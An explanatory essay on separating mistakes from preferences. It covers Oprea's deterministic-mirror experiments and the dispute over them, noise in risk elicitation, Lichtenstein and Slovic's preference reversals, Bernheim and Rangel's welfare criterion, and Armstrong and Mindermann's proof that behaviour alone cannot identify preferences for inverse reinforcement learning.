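If a person gives the same biased answer every time, repeating the question will not reveal the bias. Detecting it requires a correct answer for comparison, which preference questions rarely have. Some economists have tried to solve this problem by writing a second question that resembles the preference question but has an answer anyone can check. If people's mistakes on the second question follow the same odd pattern as their answers to the first, their answers to the first may also be mistakes.

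### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, made this comparison for two well-known patterns in how people value lotteries. In the *fourfold pattern*, people value a small chance of a prize at more than its average payout and a large chance at less. They will also pay more than the average loss to escape a small chance of losing, and less than the average to escape a large one. The other pattern is *loss aversion*, in which people turn down an even chance of winning or losing unless the possible win is much larger than the possible loss. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes both patterns, but economists have never agreed on whether it describes tastes or misjudgements.

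Oprea showed people sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 each and 10 contained nothing. Under the lottery rule, the computer opened one box at random and paid out its contents. This lottery is worth $22.50 on average, but a cautious person could reasonably value it at $20. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls a *deterministic mirror* of the lottery, the computer paid the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Someone who values the mirror at $20 would accept $21 in exchange for a certain $22.50, which no attitude to risk can justify.

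Oprea measured how much each person valued a set by having them choose, in each row of a list, between the set and a certain amount that rose by $1 a row. The row where they switched to the certain amount showed their value to within a dollar. Each of the 184 people in the main experiment faced 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, with the treatments in random order.

The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. In one of the questions about loss aversion, half the boxes contained a loss of $10 and the other half a gain. If the gain is $14, the mirror pays the average of the boxes, a certain $2, so anyone who prefers nothing to the mirror gives up $2. Yet on average people accepted the mirror only when the gain was well above the break-even $10.

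People whose lottery valuations were furthest from the average payout also tended to make the largest errors with mirrors (correlation 0.68). Only 14% of subjects showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors. Making the arithmetic easier by using four boxes instead of a hundred had little effect. The match was looser among students who could earn five times as much, at 82% for the fourfold pattern and 54% for loss aversion.

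Oprea concludes that people find lotteries hard to value and take shortcuts, and that these shortcuts produce much of what looks like a taste about risk. He also concludes that policy should not accommodate the apparent tastes that result. He leaves open whether people have real tastes about risk, but thinks their lottery valuations are unlikely to reveal them reliably.

People make errors when they value mirrors, but concluding that they also make errors with lotteries requires assuming that the same thing went wrong in both tasks. Suppose a woman overlooks the instruction about adding up the boxes and takes the mirror for a lottery. She values it at $20 because that is what the lottery is worth to her. She then gives the same answer for both tasks, but it is a mistake only for the mirror.

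### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu published a critical commentary in 2025, which Simonsohn summarised on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Before valuing the lotteries, subjects had answered four multiple-choice questions about a simple lottery, and before valuing the mirrors, four about its mirror. 75% of subjects got at least one question wrong. Among the other 25%, the median value for the mirrors was at or near the true value, while the median value for the lotteries still followed prospect theory. If these subjects understood the task best, the usual way of valuing lotteries may well reflect a preference.

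Some people also gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of it. According to the commentary, about 21% of Oprea's subjects did this, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among the subjects who had made no comprehension errors, the figure was 12%.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Subjects could guess as often as they liked, and the program corrected them each time. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 10% of subjects gave answers that fitted a lottery on all three mirror questions that could reveal this confusion.

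He also points out that people who made more errors in training valued both lotteries and mirrors further from their average payout. If those errors came from mistaking mirrors for lotteries, they should have distorted only the mirror valuations. This is a good argument against that particular confusion, but the pattern is also consistent with some people not paying much attention to either task.

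### Random answers that look like caution

Inattentive answers can make a result less precise. In a list of choices, they can also create an apparent risk preference, even if the errors are random.

Suppose a list has ten rows, each offering a choice between a risky option and a safe one. The risky option is always an even chance of $15 or nothing, which is worth $7.50 on average. The safe option is a certain $1 in the first row, $2 in the second, and so on up to $10. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, takes the safe option in the three rows that offer $8, $9 and $10. Someone who chooses at random takes it in five rows on average, so a researcher who counts safe choices will call her risk-averse, as if the lottery were worth only about $5.50 to her. If the prize is $7 instead of $15, a risk-neutral person takes the safe option in seven rows. Someone who chooses at random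 still takes it in five on average, so she will seem risk-seeking.

This can happen even if she is only occasionally careless. A risk-neutral person who ticks at random in one row out of five will average 3.4 safe choices on the first list and 6.6 on the second, so she looks slightly risk-averse on the first and slightly risk-seeking on the second.

Ola Andersson, Håkan Holm, Jean-Robert Tyran and Erik Wengström used this in their 2016 paper, *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?* Earlier studies had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more averse to risk. In a large sample of Danes, Andersson and his co-authors could make the correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion negative or positive by changing the direction in which random choices biased the results. They concluded that cognitive ability is related to how randomly people choose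 rather than to their risk preferences.

Simonsohn makes a similar point about Oprea's lists. Someone who picks a value between $0 and $25 at random will average $12.50, which is far too much for the set with ten full boxes, worth $2.50, and far too little for the set with ninety. Random guessing about losses produces the other half of the fourfold pattern. Because guessing works the same way under both payment rules, it makes the valuations of lotteries and mirrors match. It also makes the two valuations correlate across people, because a person who is careless with one is probably careless with the other.

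Guessing also helps explain how both sides can be right about the subjects who made no training errors. Oprea replies that their *mean* valuations of the mirrors were still wrong on every task, in the direction prospect theory predicts. Suppose that six people in ten value the mirror with 90 full boxes at the correct $22.50 and the other four guess at random. The median is $22.50, but the mean is about $18.50. Oprea prefers the mean because he wants to know what people's mistakes look like. About three quarters of the deviations went in prospect theory's direction, but a random guess would fall on that side of the true value 90% of the time for sets with 10 or 90 full boxes, and 75% of the time for sets with 25 or 75. So the direction of the errors isn't evidence that people used a shortcut more elaborate than guessing.

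Oprea accepts much of this. A pull towards the middle of the scale is one of the shortcuts he set out to study, and he suspects that the disagreement is partly about words. If someone guesses a lottery's value because working it out is too much trouble, the answer is unreliable whether the cause is called complexity or inattention. The critics also subtracted each person's errors on mirrors from their deviations on lotteries, to remove whatever the two had in common. According to Data Colada, the remainder was consistent with prospect theory for people who had made no training errors, but not for the others. Oprea notes that this remainder was small compared with the original pattern. So both sides seem to agree that error produced a large part of the pattern in his data.

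They still disagree about the earlier experiments, which provide the evidence for prospect theory. Incoherent answers were about six times as common in Oprea's data, which suggests that his subjects guessed more than people usually do. In his reply, Oprea leaves a full answer for later, but mentions that the only other published study with mirrors had similar results and few incoherent answers.

Simple choices avoid the pull towards the middle of a list. If people choose at random between a certain $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25, about half will take each option, which does not look like a taste for risk. In Wu's experiment with such choices, people took the lottery more often when the gain was unlikely than when it was likely, as prospect theory predicts, but they made no such distinction between mirrors. However, Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which simple choices over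 mirrors were nearly identical to those over lotteries, so the format alone evidently does not determine whether people treat the two differently.

### Making the absence of risk obvious

In 2026 Bernheim and colleagues tested the strategy on two other patterns. One was *small-stakes risk aversion*, a reluctance to take risks over a few dollars. The other was the *common ratio effect*, in which people prefer a certain sum to a good chance of a larger one, but become more willing to gamble when the chances of winning both sums shrink in the same proportion. Nielsen and Rehbeck's pair of questions based on Allais's problem had this form.

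In a typical question, a subject chose between a certain $25 and a bag of tickets that gave her an 80% chance of $30. In the riskless version, every ticket in the bag paid $24, which the screen showed as a formula for 80% of $30, so the right answer was $25. The certain amount was $1 above the bag's average payout in half of the questions and $1 below it in the other half. This was useful because someone who answered at random would choose the certain amount half the time, as a risk-neutral person would.

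At first the patterns were similar. Subjects took the safe option in 76% of the risky questions and its counterpart in 64% of the riskless ones. The common ratio effect, measured as the drop in safe choices when the chances were cut to a fifth of their original level, was 17 percentage points in the risky questions and 14 in the riskless ones.

Other subjects had to fill in a table before each choice, showing how likely each colour of ticket was and what it paid. Their risky choices were much the same, with 74% safe choices and a common ratio effect of 15 points. In the riskless questions, however, the error rate was 11% instead of 24%, and both patterns were much weaker. People who filled in the table correctly got 97% of these questions right, compared with 65% for people who made a mistake in it. Bernheim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a red box on the screen reminded people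 that the task involved no risk. They found that little of the match between risky and riskless answers remained, both when they tried to prevent confusion and when they excluded the people who were confused.

They considered six reasons why the patterns might match. Three would make the lottery choices suspect: people might misunderstand both kinds of question in the same way, take the same shortcuts in both, or make the same calculation errors. The data supported none of the three. The main reason seemed to be that people mistook riskless questions for lotteries.

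There was weaker evidence that some people did not trust their own arithmetic. A woman who works out that 80% of $30 is $24, but isn't sure of it, may prefer a plain $23. When people had filled in the table correctly and still chose wrongly, they picked the option that needed no calculation 68% of the time. When both options needed a calculation, they picked the counterpart of the safe option only 57% of the time. The woman's mistake loses her a dollar, but it gives no reason to doubt her when she says she dislikes risk.

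These results weaken the inference from mirrors to lotteries, but they don't directly refute Oprea's findings, because the patterns were different and a formula is easier to read than a hundred boxes. People may stop using the shortcuts they use with lotteries if the riskless task is too easy, and they may mistake it for a lottery if it looks too much like one. Bernheim and colleagues point out that a researcher can't tell whether a task avoids both problems by checking whether the patterns match, since that would be circular.

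Correct answers about mirrors do not guarantee sound answers about lotteries either. A woman who works out that the boxes pay $22.50 on average has solved the mirror, but with the lottery she still has to decide how much the risk bothers her, and she could misjudge that. Enke and Graeber (2026) argue in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* that risk itself makes choices difficult. They examined 948 choices between a lottery and a certain sum, each presented five times in a row, and found that people contradicted themselves more often when the lottery's payouts were more spread out. But Agranov and Ortoleva found that people often vary their answers on purpose when a hard question is repeated several times in a row, so these contradictions are weaker evidence of difficulty than they would otherwise be.

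Enke and Graeber consider it an open question whether small-stakes risk aversion and the common ratio effect are mistakes. They suggest that such patterns may also come from people's imperfect information about what is best for them. On this view, a woman who isn't sure what a lottery is worth to her might sensibly choose a safer option. In Bernheim and colleagues' terms, her choice would be improvable without being a mistake.

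### Noise in simple choices

The common ratio effect can also appear when everyone understands the questions and nobody's preferences violate independence. Suppose a woman follows the random utility model with b at 1, and the safe option's expected utility is 2 higher for her than the risky option's. She takes the safe option 88% of the time. If both options' chances of winning shrink to a fifth, the difference in expected utility shrinks to 0.4, and she takes the safe option only 60% of the time. Her preference has not changed, but the random term outweighs a smaller difference more often.

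The same calculation applies roughly to the results from Bernheim and colleagues. If all the people and questions were alike, 74% safe choices in the original questions would imply 55% safe choices after the chances shrank. The actual figure was about 59%, so this much noise would more than account for the effect. The model would predict a smaller effect if some people had very strong preferences, because they would rarely make mistakes even when the difference between the options was a fifth as large. Bernheim and colleagues say they are studying the effect itself, not testing expected utility.

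Christina McGranaghan and four co-authors, two of whom also worked on that study, addressed the problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024). They asked people for valuations instead of choices, and compared each person's valuations before and after the chances shrank. They found no evidence of a systematic preference behind the effect. They then gave the same people ordinary choices and showed how noise could produce the effect without such a preference. So noise may still cause the common ratio effect, even though the effect persists among people who understand the questions.

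Oprea's lists show that valuations can mislead too. A researcher who uses a list can shift its middle and see whether people's apparent taste for risk shifts with it. This check is more widely useful than a mirror because it doesn't require knowing the right answer to any row.

### Questions with no known answer

A mirror needs a known right answer. Oprea had one because removing the risk from a lottery leaves a sum of money, and he could assume that people prefer more money to less. There is no similar way to remove taste from a choice between the beach and the mountains and still have a question with a right answer.

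A researcher can, however, give people a preference, which economists call *inducing* a value, and see how well they express it. In the kidney study, she could give participants a scoring rule that assigns points for each year of life gained and each year of waiting, and pay them for choosing the patient with the higher score. If they made as many errors on close pairs as the original participants made reversals, applying fixed weights inconsistently would be enough to explain the reversals. But participants given a rule don't have to decide how much a year of waiting should count, and deciding may be the hard part. Their errors also couldn't show whether someone who always counts obesity against a patient would, on reflection, want to.

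## Discarding answers because of the conditions in which they were given

Even when a question has no known right answer, a researcher can look at how a person arrived at her answer. A judge can throw out a confession that police obtained by threats without knowing whether it is true. Similarly, a nurse could ignore what a patient said about dinner while half asleep, whichever dinner she named. The nurse would be choosing among answers the patient gave, rather than working out what the patient would say under ideal conditions.

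### Considered judgments

The American philosopher John Rawls wanted to test principles of justice against people's moral judgments, so he had to decide which judgments to trust. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951) first describes a competent judge, who is reasonably intelligent and well informed, open to argument, and able to imagine other people's interests as if they were her own. Her competence doesn't depend on her opinions, because Rawls planned to use competent judges' verdicts as evidence for principles, which would be circular if a judge had to hold the right principles to count as competent.

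He then sets seven conditions that a verdict must meet to be a *considered judgment* (the first row of the table combines two of them):

| Condition | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge has nothing to fear or gain from her verdict | Fear and partiality get in the way of justice |
| The case is real, familiar and not too difficult | People have had a chance to reflect on such cases |
| She has looked into the facts and heard all sides | Without the facts, only luck makes a decision just |
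| She feels certain | Judgments that seem confused even to the judge teach little |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at different times | Disagreement among them undermines confidence |
| She does not consciously apply a principle | Otherwise her verdict could not test that principle |

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) has a shorter list. Rawls sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The remaining judgments come from circumstances in which "the more common excuses and explanations for making a mistake do not obtain", but they can still be wrong. In his example from 1951, people blame a man for a trait he could not have changed, and often withdraw the judgment once someone points out that it conflicts with a rule they accept.

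Not every requirement on the list is about the conditions in which people judge. Agreement, for instance, depends on what other judges said. Requiring it would also exclude most of what people said about the harder kidney patients, who were imaginary too, even though a hospital most needs guidance on hard cases.

A researcher also can't simply apply the list to preferences. Rawls excludes self-interested judgments because a judge's own gain has no bearing on what is just, but a question about what a patient wants for dinner is about her own gain. A woman who turns down a parachute jump because it frightens her may be stating her preference accurately. Someone who hesitates may only find two options nearly equal. Anyone drawing up such a list for preferences needs some idea of what a good answer depends on, which is much less clear for preferences than for justice.

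### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can also give conflicting answers under conditions that seem perfectly good. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), students considered pairs of bets like this one:

| | If she wins | If she loses | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
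| Big bet | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them priced the big bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Across all the answers, students chose the safe bet but priced the big one higher in 42.5% of cases, and chose the big bet but priced the safe one higher in 3.1%.

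Lichtenstein and Slovic considered whether slips could explain this. Suppose that p is the chance that a person truly prefers the safe bet, r the chance that she misreports her preference when choosing, and s the chance that she misreports it when pricing. Then the share of common reversals exceeds the share of opposite ones by

(2p − 1)(s − r)

If p is one half, the predicted difference is zero however careless people are, but the actual difference was 39 percentage points. When Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to solve for p, no real number fitted their data, and one half came closest. They therefore rejected slips as the only cause.

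Slips can come closer to matching the observed reversals than that suggests. If everyone truly preferred the big bet, but chose between the bets almost at random and made only occasional pricing errors, the two kinds of reversal would appear in about 45% and 6% of cases. But people who choose at random should not feel strongly about their choices. These students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and their ratings were no lower when they reversed.

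In another experiment, 14 men played the bets for real money. Each made every choice and named every price three times, and the third time the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. The experimenter said he wanted "careful and considered judgments". Eleven of the 14 still made the common reversal, and six of them made it every time they had chosen the safe bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

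They think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. Someone who names a price starts from the prize and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone who chooses has no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. When the big bet carried the larger loss, more people chose the safe bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the size of the losses made no difference to the relative prices. A larger prize on the big bet raised its price relative to the safe bet's (0.55) but had no effect on choices (−0.03).

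Many psychologists have since described such preferences as *constructed*, meaning that a person works out a ranking in response to the question rather than looking up one she already has. On this view, neither her choice nor her price has to be a mistake. One man said that a bet's worth to him had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

The experimenter also tried to talk 11 of the men out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after he showed them how he could use their answers as a money pump, and two refused. As with MacCrimmon's subjects, the nine who changed their answers may only have been deferring to an expert, especially since he told the reluctant ones that people could call their answers irrational.

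### Ranking only what the choices agree on

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to use conflicting choices without first deciding which of them are mistakes. They describe each choice by the set of available options, X, and the *ancillary condition*, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation, such as the order of items on a form, that may affect what a person picks but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are for that person.

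It isn't always obvious whether a feature of a choice is part of the option or an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which the person chooses would no longer matter in the same way, so it is an ancillary condition. Hunger can be either. If a woman chooses on Monday what to eat the following Monday, her hunger when she eats is part of the option, but her hunger when she chooses is an ancillary condition.

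Let C(X, d) be the options she is willing to pick from X under condition d, and let G be the set of situations from which the planner takes guidance. She *unambiguously chooses* x over y, written x P* y, if

y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in G in which both x and y are available.

In other words, she never picks y when she could have x. If she sometimes picks y when she could have x and sometimes picks x when she could have y, the planner leaves the two unranked.

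A ranking of this kind can leave some pairs unranked, but it can't be circular. Bernheim and Rangel assume that the woman with three flats always picks something from any finite set of options, and that the planner knows what she would pick. If she unambiguously chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, she could pick nothing when offered all three, because each flat would be ruled out by another. Suppose instead that she makes those choices when offered two flats at a time, but picks A from the three. Then A ranks above B and B above C, while A and C remain unranked because she picks C when only those two are on offer. None of her choices is overruled, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with this property can rank a pair that theirs leaves unranked.

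The bets form the same kind of circle. A selling price amounts to a series of choices between a bet and various sums of money, and in the experiment with real money the experimenter bought the bet whenever a randomly drawn offer was at least as high as the price. Suppose a woman would sell the safe bet for $3.90 and the big bet for $6. She would then take $5 rather than the safe bet, and the big bet rather than $5, but she chooses the safe bet over the big one. If these choices don't depend on any ancillary condition, the ranking depends on what she would pick from all three:

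| Her pick from all three | What the planner can rank | What stays unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | Safe bet above big bet, big bet above $5 | Safe bet and $5 |
| Big bet | Big bet above $5, $5 above safe bet | Safe bet and big bet |
| $5 | $5 above safe bet, safe bet above big bet | Big bet and $5 |

So one comparison always remains unresolved, and which one depends on a question that Lichtenstein and Slovic never asked. The planner cannot avoid this by ignoring the three-way choice as too complicated, because the two-way choices alone would again form a circle.

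Answers that vary at random are harder to handle. If the hospital patient names dinner B three times in ten, A and B are left unranked, and the same would be true if she named B only once in a thousand times. Bernheim and Rangel consider going by what a person usually chooses, but see two problems. There are many ways to count situations, and they can favour different options. A rare situation may also be the one in which she chooses best, for example if she understands her options only when they are explained in a particular way.

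### Removing choices made under a misunderstanding

The planner may be able to rank more pairs of options if she has to respect choices from fewer situations. Bernheim and Rangel would remove a choice when the person misunderstood the options, whether by overlooking one, forgetting what it leads to or wrongly predicting its consequences. They want evidence of this that does not come from the choices themselves. Suppose a man picks x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If he had to read it in a dark room, the planner should go by his choice of x.

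They define a *mistake* as a choice that was made in one of these suspect situations and contradicts the person's choices in other situations. The person misunderstands her options rather than choosing badly among them. For example, American visitors to Britain know that traffic comes from the right, but they sometimes look only to the left, step off the kerb and get hit, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. The airline passenger who chose an aisle seat because she wrongly believed it had more legroom also made a mistake, provided she would otherwise have chosen the window.

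This standard is more demanding than asking people which of their answers they stand by. Bernheim and Rangel accept a person's statement that she neglected or misunderstood some information. But if she merely says that one choice should count and another should not, they treat her verdict as one more choice. Supporting it with another choice would raise the same problem again. Savage had not misread anything when he preferred Gamble 4 at lunch, so by this standard his answer was not a mistake, and the planner would have to leave Gambles 3 and 4 unranked for him.

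The rule gives different results for different people who reversed their preferences between bets. One man defended his price for a big bet by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter reminded him that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted he hadn't been thinking of the odds. The planner can discard that price and keep his choice of the safe bet. Another man said he used two "models", one for choosing and one for pricing, and wouldn't change them. He knew what both bets were, so the planner has no grounds for discarding either answer.

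Other people mentioned only the odds when they discussed their choices and only the prize when they discussed their prices. If ignoring part of a bet makes an answer suspect, both of their answers are suspect and the planner can use neither. If they noticed every feature but gave some of them little weight, the planner has to keep both answers, which conflict. The rule works best when someone can check what a person understood, as Bernheim and colleagues later did by having subjects fill in a table before choosing. It cannot establish how much weight the odds should have had.

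### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to a wider group of methods that economists use to correct people's choices. These methods, called *preference purification*, treat inconsistent choices as errors and reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the errors. Infante and colleagues accept that this makes sense in some cases. If confusing tariffs lead a household to pay more than it needs to for the same electricity, hardly anyone would say that it preferred the higher bill.

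For most inconsistencies, there is no such objective standard. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems unreasonable but, as with Savage's two answers, it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Joe, who picks cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. These facts may still not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he will feel drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he breaks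 no rule of reasoning if he takes it.

So removing all of Joe's errors might not leave a stable preference between cake and fruit. Anyone who assumes it must is in effect assuming that Joe contains a second Joe, who reasons perfectly but whose psychology keeps him from getting what he wants. Infante and colleagues call this second Joe the *inner rational agent* and complain that economists give no psychological account of how he reasons. Even if a rational person must rank the two, SuperReasoner might have to make up the ranking, and it would be odd to call that Joe's own preference.

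This is a strong argument against economists who, like Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, define the better choice as the one a person would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. It is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel. Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to purification, but note that it ranks options only where the choices left after discarding do not depend on the context. If Joe understands what he is choosing, Bernheim and Rangel would leave cake and fruit unranked.

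Bernheim had already set out a position that avoids much of the objection. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defines what is good for a person directly by her choices, without assuming underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. On this view, the planner respects Joe's choices because he made them, not because they are evidence of something else. This requires no inner agent, but it also means there is no correct answer that his choices could fail to match. Joe therefore can't be wrong about which item he prefers, though he can be wrong about what is on the counter.

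The distinction is harder to maintain when the supposed misunderstanding is inside the brain. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated use of an addictive drug disrupts the system that predicts rewards, so that it malfunctions when the user sees things associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made when such cues are present. But to say that the system malfunctions, one needs to know what it would predict if it worked properly, which is harder to establish than whether a room was dark. Here the objection does seem to apply to them, at least in part.

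Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had presented the philosopher Daniel Hausman as a defender of purification, but their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Thoma (2020) calls the version of their argument in Sugden's later book a powerful critique of what many recent proposals have in common.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, nobody needs to suppose that an inner agent reasoned to them. That answers the psychological complaint, but Joe's preferences would fit together equally well whether he always ranked cake first or always ranked fruit first.

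## A theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

A few visits to a cafeteria may be too little evidence to show what Joe wants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined having a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and unlimited computing power to study it. The *easy goal inference problem* is to use this table to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. The problem is easy only in that it leaves out the practical obstacles, and Christiano thought it was wide open.

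The problem matters for *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do, often so that a machine can act on it. A machine that only has to match a person can copy the table, but one meant to do better has to identify her mistakes, which the table doesn't mark. More accurate predictions don't help, because a perfect copy of the person repeats her mistakes. The machine therefore needs a model of those mistakes, and Christiano doubted that this would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. A crude model of mistakes will do for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

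The table also covers what the person says, including her answer to every preference question and whether she would take that answer back if Savage showed her his tickets.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the table alone cannot solve the problem. They divide a person into two parts. Her *reward function*, R, gives every action in every situation a number for how much she wants it. Her *planner*, p, turns that reward function into behaviour, and includes all her skill, forgetfulness and bias. (Bernheim and Rangel's planner, who chooses on other people's behalf, is something else entirely.) If π is the full list of what she does in each situation, then

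p(R) = π

An observer who knows π perfectly still has one equation with two unknowns, the planner and the reward function. Any reward function fits, because some planner will produce π from it.

For example, a hospital patient who always asks for chicken rather than fish fits all of these descriptions:

| Planner | Reward for chicken | Reward for fish | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | She wants chicken and asks for it |
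| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | She wants fish and always asks for the wrong dish |
| Asks for chicken whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | She doesn't care and asks for chicken anyway |

More realistic descriptions have opposites too. Let p be a planner with ordinary human failings, and let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Any account in which a person wants certain things and mostly gets them therefore has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour, in which she wants the reverse and mostly fails.

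A helper who doesn't know a person's reward function can't choose a plan that is sure to avoid a large loss either. Suppose the best thing the helper could do is worth 10 to her, the worst is worth −10, and the helper's plan is worth 4. The plan falls 6 short of the best. If her true reward function is the negative of this one, the plan is worth −4 and falls 14 short. The two shortfalls add up to 20 for any plan, so at least one of them is 10 or more. In general, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from Tom Everitt and his co-authors.

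### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't eliminate the theory that a patient who always orders chicken actually wants fish, even though that theory seems contrived.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that writes something out. Any program that writes out a matching planner and reward function needs only a short addition to write out the behaviour, since it just has to apply one to the other. So no matching pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a program that writes out the behaviour also needs only a short addition to produce each pair in the table. To get the first one, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and adds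 the instruction to pick the highest. If K is the length of the shortest program, then for every pair (p, R) that matches the behaviour,

K(any pair in the table) ≤ K(p, R) + c

K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. The pairs in the table are therefore close to the simplest possible, and a sensible account of the person is about as complex as its opposite.

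The argument assumes a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which c is small. Somebody could invent a language that writes the intended pair as a single 0 and needs a very long program for every other pair. The simplest pair would then be the right one, but only because the inventor already knew the answer. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, though it is hard to think of a practical one that needs a long program to apply a function or change a sign.

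A small difference in length can still matter, because under the usual version of the simplicity rule each extra bit halves a theory's probability. If the opposite of a sensible account took ten more bits, the sensible account would start out 1,024 times as probable. But the opposite may take no extra bits, since a program that looks for the lowest number need not be longer than one that looks for the highest. Further observation wouldn't change the odds in either case.

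Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account is more complex than the pairs in the table. They give three arguments. First, such an account has to specify a great deal about a person's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, people disagree about what is rational, as Slovic and Tversky found with Allais's problem, so the account depends partly on who writes it. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without success. These arguments are plausible, but the third is weak because a simple rule can be hard to find. If the conjecture is right, simplicity counts against the account people would accept. Even if it is wrong, that account is only about as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity still does not single it out.

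Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising only complicated planners favours the explanation that a person is perfectly rational and has a very long list of wants. If only complicated reward functions are penalised, the favoured explanation is that the person wants nothing. Counting the time a program takes to run does not solve the problem either. Rohin Shah points out in a note on Armstrong's informal version of the argument that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but he still considers it suggestive about the ways machine-learning researchers usually favour simple models.

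### A keyboard and an irrelevant number

Few people would take the perverse patient seriously, but the same problem arises between two fairly natural explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*.

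In Armstrong's simplified version, a woman who has heard no number values a cordless keyboard at $25, plus random noise with a standard deviation of $5. If she first hears a number s, her valuation moves a quarter of the way towards it:

valuation = ¾ × 25 + ¼ × s + noise

After hearing 80 she offers $38.75 on average, and after hearing 10 she offers $21.25. Three explanations come to mind:

| Explanation | What the keyboard is worth to her | What goes wrong | Average offer |
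|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | $25 | Random error | $25 |
| Biased planner | $25 | Pull towards s, and random error | $18.75 + s/4 |
| Odd preference | $18.75 + s/4 | Random error | $18.75 + s/4 |

Plain noise is the simplest explanation, and no single offer can rule it out. But if she hears a new random number from 0 to 99 each time, her offers will average about $31 and will rise and fall with the numbers. Each offer typically multiplies the odds against plain noise by about six, so after ten offers the odds are around 60 million to one.

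Each possible offer has exactly the same probability under both of the other explanations, so even a million offers would not change the odds between them. They are also about equally complex, because the same formula appears in the planner of one and the reward function of the other. An analyst could choose between them by penalising complexity in the reward function more heavily than complexity in the planner. That would count anchoring as a bias, but it would also treat complicated tastes in food or music as simple tastes with complicated biases.

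Asking her doesn't settle the matter. If she says the number shouldn't have affected her, an analyst who thinks she has the odd preference can reply that she likes paying more after a high number and also likes denying it.

### Normative assumptions

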